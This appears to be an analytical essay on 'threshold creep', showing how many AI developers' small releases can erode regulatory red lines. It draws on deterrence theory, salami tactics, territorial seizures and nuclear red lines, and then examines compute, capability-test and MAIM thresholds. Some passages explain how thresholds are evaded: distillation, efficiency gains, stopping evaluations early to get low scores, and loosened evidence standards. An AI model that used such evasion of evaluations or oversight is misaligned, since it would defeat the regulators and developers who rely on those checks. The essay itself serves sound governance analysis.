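# Incremental threshold creep when many AI developers each take small steps

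## What threshold creep is and who would have to stop it

Threshold creep is the gradual passing or loosening of a limit through steps that each look too small to punish. For example, governments and AI companies might agree that nobody should release a model that can solve more than 50 tasks in a 100-task test of breaking into computer systems. The best model on the market solves 45. A developer releases one that solves 47, a competitor follows with 49, and another company brings out a model that solves 51. That is only one task over the limit, and customers could already buy a model that solves 49, so nobody responds. Seven more companies each add two tasks, each citing the previous release as justification, and the tenth model solves 65. Officials would have acted at once against a single jump from 45 to 65, but no single release gave them a strong reason to.

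### Deterrence, thresholds and small steps

The example is invented, but people who study conflict have names for most of its parts. Deterrence means keeping someone from acting by making them fear what will follow. The economist Thomas Schelling used the word in that dictionary sense in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, and contrasted it with "compellence", his term for making someone do something or undo it. The deterrer is whoever issues the threat, which in the example would be the governments. The threshold, or red line, is the limit beyond which the deterrer says it will respond, here 50 tasks. Some thresholds are only unwritten shared understandings. A marginal step is a single release, training run or change in safeguards that adds little risk when judged alone.

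A fait accompli is a change that one side makes without the other's consent, so that the other must either accept it or make the effort to reverse it. In *Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of how states expand without provoking a major war, Richard Maass emphasizes that the defending side then has to start the confrontation, often knowing that reversing the change would be worse than accepting it. Schelling explained the asymmetry with two cars. A driver who stops across the road can sit still, since the other driver must choose to crash. A driver who wants the stopped car to move has to threaten to crash into it, which is harder to do convincingly. A company that has released its model is like the driver of the stopped car. Before the release, the company had to decide whether to risk a fine, but afterwards the regulator has to decide whether to take a product away from people who have started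 to rely on it.

States make this move often. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of the political scientist's book *Taking Territory*, Altman collected 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 and found that the usual method today is to seize a small area and then try to avoid war over it. Some of those who tried it misjudged the other side, and many wars since 1945 began that way. The comparison with AI is limited, though, because only one army can hold a hill, while ten companies can all reach the same test score. Driving an army off a hill recovers the hill, but a deterrer that makes one company withdraw its model may find an equal model on sale a month later.

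### Where the phrase "salami tactics" comes from

Repeating this move slice by slice is called "salami tactics", a phrase from Hungary that referred to cutting slices off a rival party. In the election of November 1945 the Hungarian Communists won 17% of the vote and the Smallholders' Party won 56%. By the summer of 1948 the Communists had absorbed the Social Democrats and led the government. Their leader, Mátyás Rákosi (1952), described how they did it in *How we took over Hungary*, an address to students of his party. In March 1946 the Communists and their allies brought workers onto the streets of Budapest to put pressure on the Smallholders, who expelled 21 of their own members of parliament. More expulsions followed, of single members or small groups, until the party began to fall apart.

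Rákosi described a similar patience in economic policy. The Communists considered the likely reaction before demanding anything, and they started with modest demands so that their opponents would have no reason to unite. They asked for government control of the banks and later for ownership of the largest ones, and they asked for the mines before the foundries and the big machine works. The state took over industry in four or five phases over several years.

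It is uncertain who coined the phrase "salami tactics". In the English version, Rákosi says that "we called" the work that. The Hungarian text, Rákosi's *Népi demokráciánk útja* (1952), has an impersonal verb, roughly "people called it that at the time", so he probably wasn't claiming to have invented the phrase. The historian Norman Stone thought it may have come from Zoltán Pfeiffer, an anti-communist politician. TIME magazine reported the address in April 1952, glossed the phrase as "demanding a little more each day", and extended it to cover the banks and the mines. People now use the phrase in that wider sense.

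Rákosi told the story as the winner and probably gave his own planning too much credit. Soviet policy in Eastern Europe hardened as the Cold War developed, and the Hungarian party took bolder steps as Moscow allowed them. Soviet troops were in the country, which, as he admitted, ruled out armed revolt. The Communists also controlled all of the state security police from its first day and refused to share posts in it with their coalition partners. So the original case of salami tactics was less gradual, and perhaps less planned, than the phrase suggests.

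Schelling applied the idea to the rivalry between the superpowers, but his best-known example is a parent who tells a child not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades around at the same depth, then goes a little deeper and claims that it all averages out. Soon the parent is shouting to the child not to swim out of sight.

The child gets away with it because nobody can spell out in advance every case that a commitment covers. No government starts a war when a few drunken soldiers stray across its border. Schelling wrote that there is always "some threshold below which the commitment is just not operative", and that even the position of that threshold is usually unclear. A challenger can look for it by committing a small trespass and calling it an accident if anyone objects. If nobody objects, the challenger carries on, and the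 trespass becomes a precedent. Schelling did not think this always works. He believed the Soviet Union had used the tactic in Cuba for a long time without seeing that American patience was limited, and he suspected that the Korean War began with a similar misjudgment.

The comparison so far involves one child and one parent. The ten AI developers are more like ten children, each standing one pace further out than the last, though each has taken only one pace.

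### Who can act as a deterrer

The strongest tools are those a state can use against AI projects abroad: economic sanctions, export bans on the specialised chips that training depends on, and sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the fullest account of sabotage, describing options that range from covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run to physical strikes on data centres. It argues that the leading AI powers already live under this threat, a condition it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The export controls it proposes are instead meant mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states.

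Sabotage suits a large and visible target, such as one state's bid to dominate all the others through AI, but it is a very poor response to the two-task release. No government would bomb a data centre over two tasks on a test, and every developer knows this. Hendrycks and colleagues seem aware of the difficulty, since they call defining the thresholds for escalation a "wicked" problem, meaning an open-ended one that no technical fix will settle.

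A regulator can fine a developer within its jurisdiction, attach conditions to a product or bar the product from the market. A foreign company that wants customers there has to comply too. Fines can be any size, so a regulator can answer a small breach with a small penalty, unlike a state that can only threaten sabotage. But enforcement takes time, because someone has to prove that a breach occurred and the company can contest the finding. Schelling noted that even people who guard their rights jealously will overlook a minor transgression because litigation costs so much. A regulator with few staff and many releases to examine has the same reason to overlook small breaches.

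Firms can also set limits for themselves. A safety framework is a company's published policy that ties capability thresholds to required safeguards. If a model reaches a given threshold, the company promises to pause training or withhold release until the safeguards are in place. The company is only loosely a "deterrer", since it restrains itself and threatens nobody else. A framework is closer to what Schelling called a commitment. He wrote that the whole purpose of a commitment is to be hard to get out of at short notice, and that one its maker could undo by declaration would be worthless from the start. A company can change its framework by publishing a new version. Bad press, resignations and worried customers may discourage it from doing so, but the company makes the decision.

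The three kinds of deterrer also depend on one another. A company that holds back a model while a competitor releases an equivalent one loses business and makes no one much safer, so it will want to know what the regulator will do about the competitor. The regulator may hesitate to restrain its own country's firms if it doubts that anyone will restrain a rival state's firms.

### What an AI threshold can measure

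Limits on AI development come in three kinds, according to what the deterrer measures: training compute, measured capability or openness of release.

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, and it is the easiest of these to count. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations on decimal numbers). Developers that cross this threshold take on extra duties and are penalized only if they neglect them. There is little room for argument about whether a model has crossed the threshold, but compute is an indirect measure of danger. Developers keep learning to get more out of the same compute, so a model just under the threshold one year may be more capable than a model that was just over it the year before. The threshold has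 then loosened in effect, even though the number is the same.

Measured capability, or what a model can do when tested, is closer to what people fear. One capability threshold is a company's promise to hold back any model that would give an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon until the company has stronger safeguards. Somebody has to choose the tests, run them and decide how much help counts as real help. Models also improve gradually, and Schelling expected erosion to be easiest when steps range continuously from trivial to serious, with no sharp break at which a deterrer would naturally act. The 50-task limit in the opening example is a capability threshold, and the model that broke it scored 51.

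Openness of release concerns who can get a model. A developer can keep a model on its own servers and sell access to it, or it can release an open-weight model by publishing the trained parameters, called weights, which anyone can then copy, alter and run. A threshold on openness might forbid publishing the weights of any model capable of attacking power grids. For similar reasons, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep the weights of the most advanced models out of the hands of terrorists and hostile regimes, and they say easy access to open-weight AI raises the risk.

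Publishing weights is a yes-or-no act, which makes this line sharper than the others only until a regulator allows the release of weaker models. The regulator then has to say how weak, which brings back the argument about test scores. Schelling saw something similar in the Soviet bloc. It had been nearly one closed territory, so an attack on any part of it looked like an attack on the whole. After Cuba joined from the other side of the world, membership became a matter of degree, and the threat to defend every member became less clear. A mistaken release of weights is also permanent, because a regulator can order a company to switch off a service, but nobody can recall files that thousands of people have copied.

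### Two questions about holding a threshold

A deterrer may have to punish even marginal steps to keep a threshold. But any one step seems too minor to justify the burden of punishing it, so developers have reason to doubt a threat to punish every one. If a step goes unpunished, the next developer can cite it as a precedent, and nobody can tell in advance which unpunished step will be the one after which the threshold no longer holds.

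Erosion by many developers may also differ from probing by one. Maass identifies four features of salami tactics: a lasting rivalry between the same actors, faits accomplis, limited scope for each, and the prospect of repetition. The ten releases in the example were limited, and each was a fait accompli. The other two features are doubtful, because the developers compete with one another but may have no quarrel with the regulator, and none of them need ever take another step. The developers also didn't set out to reach 65. Collective erosion is threshold creep of this sort, in which many actors take separate steps with no common plan.

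Punishment may work quite differently when several companies without a plan produce the scores 47, 49 and 51 than when one company with a plan does. A penalty teaches the company that receives it, but its effect on the other nine depends on how closely they are watching and how soon one of them can supply what the punished company withheld. The comparison is hard because the scores look the same in both cases, so theories built for a single challenger seem at first glance to fit several companies too.

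## How one challenger gains ground in small steps

Scholars of conflict have studied the case of a single challenger in the most detail. Richard Maass's model in *Salami Tactics* is simple enough to work through by hand. It has one challenger and one defender, who acts as the deterrer. The challenger decides whether to attempt a fait accompli, taking something without waiting for the defender to agree, and the defender then decides whether to retaliate. Older models of war usually leave out this move, because they have one state make a demand that the other grants or refuses.

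### What the defender weighs

Suppose the challenger takes influence worth i. Maass assumes that the two sides compete over a fixed amount of influence, so the defender loses i. A defender who accepts this loss may expect to lose a further x later, because the challenger has succeeded once. The defender's total expected loss from accepting is then i + x.

The defender loses r by retaliating, whether or not it works. Maass counts sanctions and other non-military penalties as retaliation, as well as war, so r can be small. With probability v the retaliation succeeds, and the defender recovers the slice and avoids the further losses. With probability 1 − v it fails, and the defender loses i + x as well as r. The expected loss from retaliating is therefore r + (1 − v)(i + x).

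The defender should accept when accepting is cheaper, that is, when i + x < r + (1 − v)(i + x). Subtracting (1 − v)(i + x) from both sides leaves

r > v(i + x).

Retaliation costs r and buys a chance v of saving i + x. A sensible defender won't pay more than that chance is worth.

Suppose a challenger wants ten slices, each worth 1, and that a defender who retaliates loses 4 and succeeds 80% of the time. The first slice alone isn't worth defending, because the defender would lose 4 to save 0.8 on average. But if the defender is certain that the other nine will follow, i + x is 10, retaliation saves 8 on average, and the defender should retaliate. If it sees only a 30% chance that the challenger will take the other nine, x is 2.7. Retaliation then saves 0.8 × 3.7 = 2.96 on average, and the defender should accept the loss of the first slice. The defender does equally well either way when x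 is 4, which corresponds to a 44% chance that the rest will follow.

The challenger takes the same step in both cases. Only the defender's estimate of how much more the challenger plans to take differs, and the challenger has good reason to keep that estimate low.

A cautious defender might accept the first slice and wait for better evidence. Maass's model covers one slice at a time, but repeating the calculation for later slices shows what the defender loses by waiting.

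| Slice just taken | Slices that could still follow | Chance of continuation above which retaliation pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 9 | 44% |
| 2nd | 8 | 50% |
| 3rd | 7 | 57% |
| 4th | 6 | 67% |
| 5th | 5 | 80% |
| 6th | 4 | 100% (break-even at best) |
| 7th or later | 3 or fewer | never pays |

The chance needed to justify retaliation rises with each slice because there is less left to protect. Suppose a defender's suspicion is 30%, 45%, 55%, 65% and 75% at the first five slices. Each time it is just too low to justify retaliation, and from the sixth slice on even certainty wouldn't be enough. The defender loses all ten slices without ever miscalculating, although retaliating at the first would have saved 8 at a loss of 4.

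This assumes that retaliation can win back only the newest slice. A defender able to recover everything at once could wait longer, though challengers tend to use the time to strengthen their hold on what they have taken, which lowers v.

In Maass's model, retaliation hurts the challenger, but the defender benefits only if it regains the slice. Governments often also punish to warn others who are watching, and the formula has no separate term for that motive.

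### What the challenger weighs

Making the attempt costs the challenger c. It gains i, plus any further gains it expects the first success to make possible. I do not assume that these further gains are the same as the losses the defender fears.

 Call these g. The two can differ widely, because the challenger knows its own plans and the defender has to guess them.

If p is the chance that the defender accepts, and u is the punishment the challenger suffers if it doesn't, then Maass has the challenger go ahead when

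(1 − v(1 − p))(i + g) > c + (1 − p)u.

If the challenger is sure of acceptance, p is 1 and the condition reduces to i + g > c, so the gains only have to exceed the cost of the attempt. If it is sure of retaliation, p is 0 and the condition becomes (1 − v)(i + g) > c + u, because it keeps its gains only if the retaliation fails but suffers the punishment in either case.

A challenger can take a slice without reprisal if it is larger than c − g, since a smaller one isn't worth the trouble, and smaller than r/v − x, since the defender will respond to a larger one. With the numbers above, r/v is 5, so a defender with no fear of further losses would tolerate any slice worth less than 5, while one whose x is 2.7 would tolerate only slices below 2.3. Some slice fits the range whenever r > v(c + x − g). If the challenger plans to take much more than the defender suspects, the right-hand side is negative,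 and there is always a slice small enough to avoid reprisal.

Maass lists five conditions that favour slicing, one for each of these quantities:

- Retaliation is expensive for the defender (high r).
- Retaliation is unlikely to reverse the gain (low v).
- The attempt is cheap (low c).
- The defender has little fear of further losses (low x).
- The challenger expects plenty more to follow (high g).

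Challengers can influence most of these variables. They raise r by threatening to hit back, and they lower v by moving fast and changing things on the ground. Sympathetic locals keep c down. To lower x, a challenger claims a legal right, promises that this is the last demand, or blames somebody else, which gives people on the other side who favour restraint an argument to use. Hitler, for example, justified annexing Austria by appealing to national self-determination. Frequent and brazen seizures make such reassurances hard to believe.

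If retaliation is unlikely to work (a low v), a defender may have no reason to retaliate even when it expects to lose everything (a high x). If retaliation in the ten-slice example worked only 30% of the time, a defender certain of losing all ten slices would give up 4 to save an average of 3, so a challenger whose gains are hard to reverse doesn't need to hide its plans.

The four features by which Maass defines salami tactics fit the same framework. The lasting rivalry accounts for x, because a defender fears further losses only if it expects to face the same challenger again. Maass therefore leaves out episodes he regards as isolated, such as China's recovery of Hong Kong. The fait accompli makes the defender choose between r and v(i + x), and limited scope keeps i small. The remaining feature, repetition, only has to be a prospect. Maass is defining a policy, so a first slice that fails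 can still count as salami tactics, and the challenger doesn't need a master plan.

### Florida and Crimea

Maass's historical case is the American annexation of Spanish Florida. In 1810 President James Madison sent an agent, William Wykoff, to tell the settlers of West Florida that the United States would welcome them if they broke with Spain. Rebels took the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge that September, and Madison announced the annexation of the district a month later. American forces took Mobile in 1813 without a fight. In East Florida another agent, with 70 Georgians and nine Floridians, seized a border town and an island in 1812. Madison disowned him but told the governor of Georgia not to make the rebels hand the territory back. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson, who had orders to deal with the Seminoles, also seized nearly every remaining Spanish fort. Spain ceded Florida in a treaty the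 following year.

All five conditions held. Spain was fighting rebels across South America, and its leaders thought a war with the United States would be a disaster. The European powers had agreed not to give Spain military aid. By the end Spain held a single outpost in Florida, so there was little left to restore. The Americans spent little, and even Jackson's campaign took only a little over a thousand men against garrisons that mostly surrendered. They also told Spain that private adventurers were to blame, and they offered a firm border with Spanish Mexico, which was what Spain wanted most. Six years after negotiating the treaty that set this border, John Quincy Adams told the American envoy in Mexico to raise the question of moving it.

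Crimea illustrates the other branch of the model, in which the challenger expects retaliation and goes ahead anyway. Suppose the defender loses the equivalent of one slice by retaliating and has only a 20% chance of reversing the gain. A defender who fears losing all ten slices will retaliate, because doing so saves two on average. The challenger expects to keep eight, so it proceeds unless it would lose more than that from the attempt and the punishment combined.

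Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, six years after its war in Georgia. Maass thinks Vladimir Putin probably expected sanctions. Putin wanted to keep Ukraine out of NATO and to secure the naval base at Sevastopol, and his approval rating rose by about 20 points after the annexation. A speaker in the Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* said Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and most of its navy, with one Ukrainian casualty. President Obama ruled out war, and the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions in stages.

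By the end of 2015 Russia's prime minister estimated that those sanctions had cost his country more than $100 billion. But Maass points out that oil still sold for roughly $100 a barrel into August 2014, so Putin probably expected milder damage than he got. The sanctions he expected did not deter him, but we can't tell from this case whether he would have gone ahead if he had foreseen the full cost.

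These two cases illustrate the model more than they test it. Maass chose them because they fit its assumptions, and he leaves cases where a state could have advanced in small steps but didn't for future work. He also judged how costly or reversible each step was after the fact, which makes it easier to find that the cases fit the model.

### Why a defender may concede without end

In Maass's model, a slice has no effect on who would win a fight. In practice, a hilltop, a port or a weapons programme can make its holder stronger in the next dispute. Fearon (1996) examines this case in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. Although each concession leaves the defender weaker when the next demand arrives, the defender may rationally keep conceding as long as each step shifts the balance of strength only slightly, and fight only when a single step would shift it a great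 deal.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Two countries dispute 100 square kilometres, of which the defender holds 60. Its chance of winning a war equals its share of the land, 60%. The winner would keep all the land permanently, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 square kilometres by fighting. Fighting now is therefore worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the defender. The defender values each year at nine-tenths of the year before, so the current year carries a tenth of the total weight and all later years together carry nine-tenths.

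The challenger now demands 1 square kilometre. A defender who gives it up has 59 this year and can still fight next year, when fighting will be worth 49. Conceding is therefore worth 0.1 × 59 + 0.9 × 49 = 50, the same as fighting now, so the defender gains nothing by going to war. A year later, both values are 1 lower and still equal. The defender can keep conceding for fifty years, until it holds 10 square kilometres and fighting is worth nothing. The challenger can then take the rest at once.

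If the challenger instead demands 10 square kilometres at once, the defender fights, because conceding would be worth only 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 40 = 41. The defender also fights over a single square kilometre containing a fortress if losing the fortress would cut its chance of winning from 60% to 50%, because conceding would then be worth only 41.9. The challenger might promise never to take advantage of the fortress, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was stronger. Theorists call this a commitment problem.

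The defender gives way for different reasons in the two models. Maass's defender doubts that many more slices will follow. The defender in the land example knows that they will but gives way anyway, because the worst losses are far off and a war would bring heavy losses now. Better intelligence about the challenger's plans would therefore help only Maass's defender. Maass's notes, however, cite an objection by Thomas Chadefaux, who observed that Fearon's peaceful result fails when one state cares more about the future than the other.

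Neither account explains why a challenger would seize something instead of demanding it. Ahmer Tarar's 2016 article, *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli*, offers two reasons. As Maass summarises them, a commitment problem can make seizure a better choice than bargaining, and a lack of information can make it an alternative to going to war or accepting an ultimatum. But in Tarar's model the defender can only give in or go to war, and the challenger doesn't try to seize anything more afterwards. Many seizures do happen only once. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy magazine, gives the example of Egypt's nationalization of the Suez Canal in 1956, which was neither gradual nor backed by threats.

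### How often states take land this way

The best evidence on how common these seizures are comes from Dan Altman, who studied territory because gains there are comparatively easy to identify. In slides published by the research company NSI (2018), he distinguished three ways of taking it. Iraq took Kuwait in 1990 by brute force, Germany got the Sudetenland in 1938 by coercion, and Russia took Crimea by fait accompli. Coercion works only if the threat is believed, whereas a state can take territory by fait accompli without being believed, although being believed helps it keep the territory.

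Altman's 2017 research note *By fait accompli, not coercion* compares land grabs from 1918 to 2016 with publicly declared threats that led a state to hand over territory. Altman counted 112 land grabs and only thirteen successful threats, a ratio of nearly nine to one. Because the comparison covers gains and not attempts, it doesn't show that a land grab is nine times as likely to succeed as a threat. It also leaves out threats made in private, some of which may have worked.

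In his doctoral thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted grey areas, either islands that lie awkwardly between two countries or places where the border is ambiguous. He argues that challengers look for gaps in an adversary's red lines and take as much as they can without openly crossing them. Grey areas are more attractive targets because seizing them is less likely to start a war.

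In another article, *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), Altman writes that states before 1945 often started a war and then occupied large territories, whereas they now increasingly pick places with few inhabitants and no garrison. Altman concludes that the risk of war restrains states, and that the international norm against changing borders has had much less effect than scholars believed. The shift in targets fits Maass's rule fairly well, because a thinly populated and undefended place has a small i and is easy to seize.

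The motives fit less well. *Taking Territory* (Altman, 2026) traces many seizures to concerns about image, domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers. A general who wants a promotion may ignore consequences that a government would weigh. Kofman (2020), in *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy*, recalls that Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 without expecting the British navy to come. He argues that leaders in such cases mostly misjudge the other side's will to fight, and that the balance of military forces matters much less than defence planners assume.

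Most of this evidence concerns single seizures. Repeated slicing by one state against another is rare. In Altman's data only a few cases since 1918 resemble it:

- Germany in the 1930s
- Bolivia and Paraguay in the 1930s
- Japan and the Soviet Union in the 1930s
- India and China, especially from 1959 to 1962
- Vietnam and Cambodia from 1975 to 1979
- Ecuador and Peru over many decades
- several claimants in the Spratly Islands

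The data support the idea that a limited fait accompli often succeeds, but offer much less support for the idea that one success leads to another. Perhaps most challengers wanted only one thing, or perhaps a first seizure alarms the defender enough to prevent a second, as Maass's x would predict. The counting method probably explains part of the result, because a data set of land grabs will miss smaller moves that Maass would count as slices, such as new patrol routes or the border fences that Russian forces have shifted by night in Georgia.

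### From land to technology

The preference for grey areas is the part of this evidence that applies best to AI, because a developer who wants to avoid a penalty has the same reason as an army to stay where the rule is unclear. The two-thirds figure describes islands and borders, so it doesn't apply to AI.

An open-weight release can't be reversed, so v is zero in Maass's rule, and r > v(i + x) holds for any cost of retaliation above zero, however much the deterrer fears what comes next. Taken literally, the rule implies that the deterrer should never respond to such a release. That conclusion is hard to accept, and it depends heavily on the rule leaving out the value of warning others. But when a company sells access to a model on its own servers, v can be high, at least for that one model.

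The assumption of a fixed stock of influence also does not hold for AI. Spain lost exactly the land that the United States gained, but a regulator whose citizens use a new AI model may gain from the release as well as lose. That lowers i and makes each step easier to accept. But unlike land, AI capability has no tenth and final slice, and later steps may be more dangerous than earlier ones. The stake can therefore grow while the deterrer waits, whereas in the table above it shrank.

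Fearon's argument applies most directly to rivalry between states, because advanced AI could change which state would win a conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a threat of sabotage aimed at a sudden bid for dominance, which resembles the demand for the fortress. But a state that reached dominance through many small improvements might never give its rivals a moment when fighting was clearly better than waiting.

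Territorial data include the seizures that happened but not the ones that states considered and dropped, so they can't show how often deterrence worked. Any record of AI releases would have the same gap. AI steps can also be harder to verify than seizures, because soldiers on an island are visible, while two testers can disagree about whether a model has passed a capability threshold. A deterrer who can't establish that a step took place never gets as far as weighing r against v(i + x).

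## Where AI thresholds can be crossed by degrees

If a deterrer can't see or judge a step, it may have drawn its red line in a bad place. In his thesis, Altman identifies four weaknesses in red lines and argues that a line with any of them is especially vulnerable to faits accomplis.

A line is arbitrary if it divides a continuous range at a point where nothing important changes, so that crossing it looks much like the step before. It is imprecise if people can't tell exactly where it is, incomplete if a challenger can reach the forbidden result without crossing it, and unverifiable if the deterrer can't find out whether anyone has crossed it. Many lines have more than one of these faults, or have one only in part. A firmly announced line can still be imprecise, as when a government says plainly that it won't tolerate "serious" violations.

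In the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, one of Altman's two case studies, each side found a move that the other side's line did not cover. Soviet forces closed the roads and railways into West Berlin without firing on anyone. The Western allies then flew in supplies, so the Soviets had to either shoot down transport planes or let them through.

### Four weak lines around the bomb

Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to AI than land is, because a country approaches a bomb through a long series of technical steps, many with civilian uses. Governments that want to stop that country must choose which step to forbid, and each choice has had problems.

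India exploited an imprecise line in its agreements with Canada and the United States, which had supplied it with a reactor for peaceful use. In May 1974, it detonated a device containing plutonium from that reactor and called the event a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The Carnegie Endowment (2008), an American think tank, treats this as a violation of the agreements, but India could use the word "peaceful" to argue otherwise. India still faced some consequences. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), its experience after 1974 was a warning that further tests would certainly bring harsher sanctions, but it tested again in 1998.

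Israel's nuclear policy shows how a threshold can be incomplete. Israel promised not to be the first country to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East, and in 1968 its ambassador in Washington, Yitzhak Rabin, told American officials that a weapon nobody had tested or announced would not count. Under that definition, Israel could build weapons without breaking its promise, as long as it did not test or announce them. Outside experts have long believed that Israel has a nuclear arsenal, but it has never declared one or openly tested a weapon.

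Iran's enrichment of uranium shows how an arbitrary limit can fail. In 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, warned Iran not to accumulate one bomb's worth of uranium enriched to 20%. *Our Iran Policy Has Failed*, published by JINSA, a Washington institute that favours a harder policy, argues that Iran worked around this limit. Ten years later Iran had produced several times that amount, and Israeli officials were warning it not to enrich above 60%. Enriched uranium gets steadily closer to weapons grade, usually about 90%, but nothing sudden happens at 20% or 60%.

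A line against building the weapon itself would not be arbitrary, but Brewer and Miller (2021) explain in *A Redline for Iran?* why it would be hard to enforce. They estimated that Iran could make enough enriched uranium for one bomb in perhaps a month. Turning it into a weapon that a missile could carry would take another year or two, but inspectors don't track that work, so other countries would find it much harder to detect and stop than enrichment.

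A government can therefore forbid what it fears and struggle to see whether anyone has done it, or forbid something inspectors can measure and have to defend a number that nobody thinks is special. People who draw lines for AI face the same choice. The cases above show how a challenger can use a weakness to soften the response, but they don't prove that the weaknesses caused the failures, because India might have tested its device whatever the agreements said.

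### Training compute

The EU's compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations is very precise, and so is the 10²⁶ threshold in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. Domestic regulators can verify compute fairly easily because they can require developers to keep records of their training runs, but foreign governments have to estimate it.

The tenfold gap between the two numbers suggests how arbitrary they are. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations is not noticeably safer than one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵. The arbitrariness matters less than it would for a ban, since crossing a threshold only brings extra duties. The more serious fault of compute limits is that developers can add capability in several ways that a count of training operations misses or understates.

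More efficient training lets developers build more capable models without crossing a compute threshold, and its gains compound. Suppose that every year developers learn to get the same result from half the compute. After three years, a company that stays at 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold, will have a model as good as one that would have needed 7.2 × 10²⁵ at the start. It will never have crossed the threshold or done anything in a single year that a regulator would notice. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold gives a real example in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers by building its R1 model with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models had needed, and its developers gave part of the credit to better algorithms. The Future Society's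 *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, which summarizes a discussion of red lines among 76 experts at a London conference in December 2025, lists efficiency gains among the main difficulties for rules based on compute.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's skill at the tasks those answers cover. If the large model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and the small one took 5 × 10²⁴, counting only the small model's training puts it well below the European threshold, although much of its ability comes from a training run well above it.

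Developers also improve models after the main training run. Both laws count later training towards the total, but it can use comparatively little compute. Scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and check its own work, may need no extra training. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from MIRI, a nonprofit that favours forestalling advanced AI altogether, David Abecassis points out that even the developers can't fully foresee these gains early in the process.

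Finally, users can spend more compute when they run the model. If a model breaks into a given computer system on one attempt in five, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who lets it try ten times will succeed about 89% of the time, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Training compute is the same for one attempt as for ten. This approach works particularly well for tasks where success is obvious, as it usually is in hacking.

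Legislators foresaw some of this. The European Commission can amend the European threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and it can designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training used less compute. California's law requires a state agency to recommend changes to its definitions every year, beginning in 2027. To hold the level of danger constant, regulators would have to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. But developers will ask for a higher one as more models exceed it, many of them quite ordinary by then. Regulators who agree each time will gradually loosen the threshold, even though each decision is reasonable on its own.

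### Capability tests

Capability thresholds avoid most of these loopholes because efficiency gains, distillation and scaffolding should all show up in what a model can do, but that is difficult to measure.

The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers can get a model to do and what a more skilful or patient user could. In the example of the 50-task limit, testers who spend a week on a model might get a score of 48, while hackers who spend six months building tools around it might get 60. A developer that wants a low score can get one without cheating by ending its tests early. Regulators can require a minimum effort, but they must then decide how much is enough, and attackers will keep finding better methods after the test.

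Tests also become less useful as models improve. Once models solve 97 or 98 of 100 tasks, a much stronger model can score only two or three points higher, so the test no longer distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones. Testers then need harder tasks. A limit of 50 on the old test doesn't correspond to any particular score on the new one, so somebody has to set the limit again, probably while several companies are waiting to release models.

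Even a good test is noisy. Suppose a model's true ability sits exactly at the limit, so that it solves each task half the time. Luck will typically move its score about five points up or down. If a regulator wants to be 95% sure that a model really exceeds the limit before it punishes anyone, it has to wait for a score of 59. Releases that score 51, 53, 55 and 57 can all pass as measurement error. Nor can the regulator easily show that one release improved on the last. To tell a two-point rise from luck with the usual degree of confidence, testers would need roughly 4,800 tasks for each model. (These figures treat the tasks as independent, which real ones seldom are.)

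The noise matters much less if the regulator compares each model with a fixed starting point. The rise from 45 to 65 across ten releases is far too large to be luck, though each two-point step could have been.

The result also depends on the burden of proof. Some companies apply stronger safeguards when they "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI used these words in August 2026 about its model Astra and the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Under such a rule, the company has to show that a model is below the limit. In the same 100-task test, it could be 95% sure of that only with a score of 41 or lower. Requiring proof of safety instead of proof of danger therefore lowers the score at which the rule takes effect from 59 to 42. This is a large difference for small steps, because most of the releases in the opening example scored between those two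 numbers.

The precautionary rule can still loosen gradually. Staff at the company decide how much evidence is enough to rule out a danger, and outsiders can't easily check that decision. A company under commercial pressure might accept slightly weaker evidence for each new model without changing the wording of its framework.

### MAIM's line: fully autonomous AI research

States that threaten sabotage need a line that their rivals can recognise. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) propose treating it as grounds for disruption if a state has a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation of AI on their own. They call this an "intelligence recursion" and define it as fully autonomous AI research and development, distinct from today's AI-assisted research. A state that achieved it first might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, or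 lose control of what it built.

This line is less arbitrary than a number of operations, because the point at which no human takes part is a natural place to stop. But the word "fully" puts every project with some human involvement on the permitted side. Some simple arithmetic shows why that matters. Suppose AI systems take over a share s of the research work and do it almost instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast:

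- At 26% it goes about 1.35 times as fast.
- At 50% it goes twice as fast.
- At 90% it goes ten times as fast.
- At 99% it goes a hundred times as fast.

Real research would speed up less, because experiments need chips and time. Still, a state could automate 99% of its research and gain most of the advantage that MAIM is meant to prevent, while staying below the line as defined. Later steps also matter much more than earlier ones, since going from 90% to 99% multiplies the speed by ten.

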